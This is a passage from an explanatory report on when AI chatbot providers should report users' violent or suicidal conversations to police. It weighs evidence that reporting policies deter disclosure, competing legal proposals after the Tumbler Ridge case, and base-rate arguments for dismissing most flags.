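Some warnings come too late for any reviewer to act on. *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack*, a study of the 2018 shooting in Pittsburgh, found that the attacker's only clear statement of intent online came about a minute before the attack.

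### Does the fear of being reported silence people?

A mistaken report can harm people other than the user, because those who hear about it may stop confiding in the chatbot. The closest evidence comes from therapy. For *Non-disclosing youth* (2022), McGillivray, Rheinberger and colleagues surveyed 513 Australians aged 16 to 25 who had had suicidal thoughts and seen a mental health professional in the past year. About 39% had never told the professional about those thoughts, most commonly because they were concerned that what they said wouldn't stay confidential.

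*When the clinician becomes the manager* cites a study in which 70% of therapy clients who hid suicidal thoughts feared practical consequences, mainly a forced hospital stay. Nearly half said they would be more open if that threat were smaller.

People also stay silent for reasons other than fear of being reported. *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats* describes two American online surveys in which 37% to 38% of people with suicidal thoughts had kept them from their clinician. Among everyone who had withheld suicidal thoughts, depression, abuse or sexual assault, more than 70% said they were embarrassed, and a promise not to call the police wouldn't remove that embarrassment.

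American soldiers were two to four times as likely to report mental health problems on an anonymous screening test as on the standard one, according to Fox News. Fear, Seddon and colleagues (2012), in *Does anonymity increase the reporting of mental health symptoms?*, gave 315 British personnel in Iraq an anonymous questionnaire and 296 one that asked for contact details. The anonymous group reported more post-traumatic stress, but the groups did not differ significantly on common mental disorders. Soldiers have careers to protect, so anonymity might matter less to ordinary chatbot users.

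*When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) cites research done after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American government surveillance in 2013. People viewed privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles less often and made fewer searches for terms they thought might attract the government's attention. Cheon and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence applies only by analogy. Looking up a terrorist group is also quite different from asking for help.

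Chatbot users seem to worry about privacy but still share personal information. In a survey of 300 American ChatGPT users, *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) found that 82% considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. The participants doubted that their chats would stay private, yet nearly half had discussed their health with ChatGPT. PPC Land reported that in a DuckDuckGo survey of 1,944 American adults, 32% of AI users had told a chatbot something they had kept from people close to them. DuckDuckGo markets itself on privacy, so it has an interest in the result.

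Control over stored chats may affect how much people confide. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, showed descriptions of privacy controls to 354 Americans who used chatbots for emotional support. The ability to delete what they had written increased their willingness to confide more than any other kind of control. The situations were imagined, so their real behavior might differ. But a provider that keeps a flagged chat after the user deletes it weakens the protection these people valued most.

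Nobody appears to have published a study of whether ChatGPT users confided less after OpenAI disclosed in August 2025 that it might report them. OpenAI could look for a change in its own data, or vary how clearly it explains its reporting policy and see whether people with suicidal thoughts write less. Reporting seems likely to silence some people, but the size of the effect is unknown.

The decision rule judges cases one at a time, so it leaves out a harm that the policy itself may cause. People may fall silent because they know a reporting policy exists, even if every report is correct. A provider has to count that harm against the policy as a whole. In the base-rate example, the policy is worthwhile only if 720 × B is greater than 5,000 × C plus the harm done by the silence.

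Clear rules might reduce that harm. *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support* quotes a student who held back from a university counselor partly because they didn't know the state's reporting laws. Users may speak more freely if they know that a provider won't call the police over suicidal thoughts.

### Four positions on what should happen

After Tumbler Ridge, David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, backed a national threshold that would require AI companies to report people who plot and threaten violence. Sean Fraser, Canada's justice minister, said the government needed to understand which conversations the police are "currently blind to", according to the radio station 620 CKRM. The case for requiring reports is that the police can't act on a danger they don't know about, and that a company shouldn't be free to keep it from them.

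Each time the threshold is lowered, most of the additional people reported are harmless. Suppose the reviewers in the invented example lower their threshold and report 90% of the planners and 3% of the harmless users. They would catch 90 more planners but report 10,000 more harmless people, so only about one in 112 of the extra reports would be right. Supporters of a lower threshold need to justify these extra reports as well as the average report.

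Emily Laidlaw, the Calgary law professor who warned that a duty to report every suspicion would overwhelm the police, is open to a more limited duty to report serious threats even if they aren't imminent. In *The push to regulate chatbots after Tumbler Ridge is raising privacy fears* (Osman, 2026), she says the government would have to define the threshold very narrowly. Lior's proposed duty is similarly limited.

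Cheon and colleagues propose more detailed wording. They would normally allow a report only if a person has reviewed the conversation and found a serious, imminent risk to an identifiable target. They make an exception for concrete preparations, such as getting a weapon or scouting a location, if the reviewer has confirmed an intent to attack and a realistic chance of carrying it out. The provider would handle lesser concerns with warnings, account restrictions and referrals to counseling.

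This seems the best of the proposed rules, because preparation is stronger evidence than angry words and doesn't depend on a date. It might still have missed Van Rootselaar if the chats OpenAI reviewed in June 2025 contained a violent scenario but no preparations.

Others want the law to protect chats much as it protects therapy. Sam Altman has proposed an "AI privilege" that would make talking to a chatbot more like talking to a doctor or lawyer. He has pointed out that chats lack this protection, as Tech Issues Today notes. They still had none in American courts in August 2026, according to TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026).

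A privilege mainly limits what courts can demand or use as evidence, so it wouldn't necessarily stop a provider from reporting a threat. Altman's version, in a September 2025 post on OpenAI's website, made exceptions for threats to someone's life and plans to harm others. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in a privilege, because it could keep chats out of lawsuits against the company.

Civil-liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation want the police to get a warrant before they read people's chats. A provider's voluntary report avoids that step. Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario, told Osman that governments with the power to demand personal information will always find a reason to use it. Michelle Rempel Garner, a Conservative member of Canada's parliament, has proposed a bill under which a judge would decide whether anyone could have access to that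 information. If reports about users also needed a judge's approval, the delay would do little harm when an attack is months away but could be disastrous when it is an hour away, so any such rule would need an emergency exception.

Cheon and colleagues suggest that a court should review a reported conversation before prosecutors can use it to punish the user for the conversation itself. This would protect users without delaying the report. The police could still visit at once, and prosecutors could still use the conversation as evidence of other crimes. Because a mistaken report would do less harm, reporting would be justified at a somewhat lower probability of danger.

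Researchers at McGill University's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy would rather regulate how companies design chatbots. In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a memo to two Canadian ministers, Owen and Hayes (2026) call reporting a last resort that works only once harm is close. They want companies to assess the risks their products create, publish plans to reduce them, and disclose how they decide when to call the police. Taylor Owen also told Osman that privacy concerns are legitimate, but that companies already monitor conversations and outsiders don't know how.

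An advantage of better design is that a chatbot can refuse to help plan a shooting without sending officers to anyone's home. Better design might have made the most difference for Jonathan Gavalas, if the claims about Gemini's replies are true. But a reviewer would still have to decide what to do about a man who bought a rifle before he opened the app. Owen and Hayes accept that the fear of reporting too much is "not entirely unreasonable", and object mainly to leaving that judgment to one company.

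### Disagreements about facts and about values

Some of these disputes would shrink if companies published better data. Laidlaw's worry about police capacity depends partly on how many reports police receive. A few hundred a quarter, spread across many countries, probably wouldn't overwhelm them, but 500,000 unreviewed flags would. Eby's position depends on how often police can stop an attack after a warning. How many users would stop seeking help and how much safer design reduces violence are also questions of fact.

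Other disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Two people could accept that one report in eight is right and still disagree about whether a chance to stop one attack justifies frightening seven families. Some people also think it's worse to send the police to an innocent person than to fail to prevent someone else's crime, in which case C should count for more than its consequences alone suggest. Cheon and colleagues start from the view that private chats deserve protection unless the company can justify an exception, and they say openly that this is a choice of values. Cavoukian would presumably still object to broad government access even if a study found that it silenced nobody.

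Deciding who should set the threshold is also mostly a question of values. A company knows its software best, but it has an interest in protecting its reputation and limiting its legal costs. Since a threshold trades one group's safety against another's privacy, a legislature or regulator should set at least the broad terms. Companies could then work out the details, subject to inspection.

### When doing nothing is right

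The right response to most flags is to do nothing. In the base-rate example, reviewers dismiss about 495,000 flags, of which only 180, or about one in 2,750, involve a real planner. Reporting users to the police at that probability would be unjustified. Even messaging them could do more harm than good, because it would tell thousands of harmless people that a stranger had read their chats.

Doing nothing is clearly right if the surrounding conversation shows that the alarming passage is fiction, a quotation, or a work-related question. It is often right if the danger has passed. For example, a woman who wrote on Sunday that she wanted to die may have written on Tuesday that she had told her sister and seen a doctor. A message about Sunday might only embarrass her. Doing nothing can also be right if the only available action would make things worse, such as emailing an account that a violent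 partner reads.

A long queue, a wish to avoid bad publicity and the hope that someone else will notice are not good reasons to do nothing. A reviewer's uncertainty about the user's intent is not a good reason either, if a milder response would be safe.

The reviewer should record the decision in a few lines: what they read, what suggested danger, what suggested otherwise, and what new fact would change their mind. Cheon and colleagues want companies to record their reasons when they don't tell a user about a referral, and it makes sense for reviewers to do the same when they close a worrying case. Company lawyers may dislike such notes because a plaintiff could use them, but the notes would also protect a reviewer whose sensible judgment turned out to be wrong.

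Most dismissed cases need no recheck. A borderline case should go to a second reviewer who hasn't seen the first one's conclusion. This review should happen the same day if the possible danger is suicide and within a week if it is a distant attack. After that, the provider should reopen the case only for a new reason, such as another flag, a second account, a worried email from a relative, or a lower referral threshold. Without that limit, a single dismissed flag could lead to permanent surveillance of someone who did nothing wrong.

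If the provider decides to ban the user but not report them, the second review should happen before the ban, while the account can still produce new evidence. The provider could keep the note for a year and delete the conversation sooner, unless the law requires it to keep the conversation. A 90-day limit on the note would have been too short in the Tumbler Ridge case, where about eight months passed between the review and the attack.
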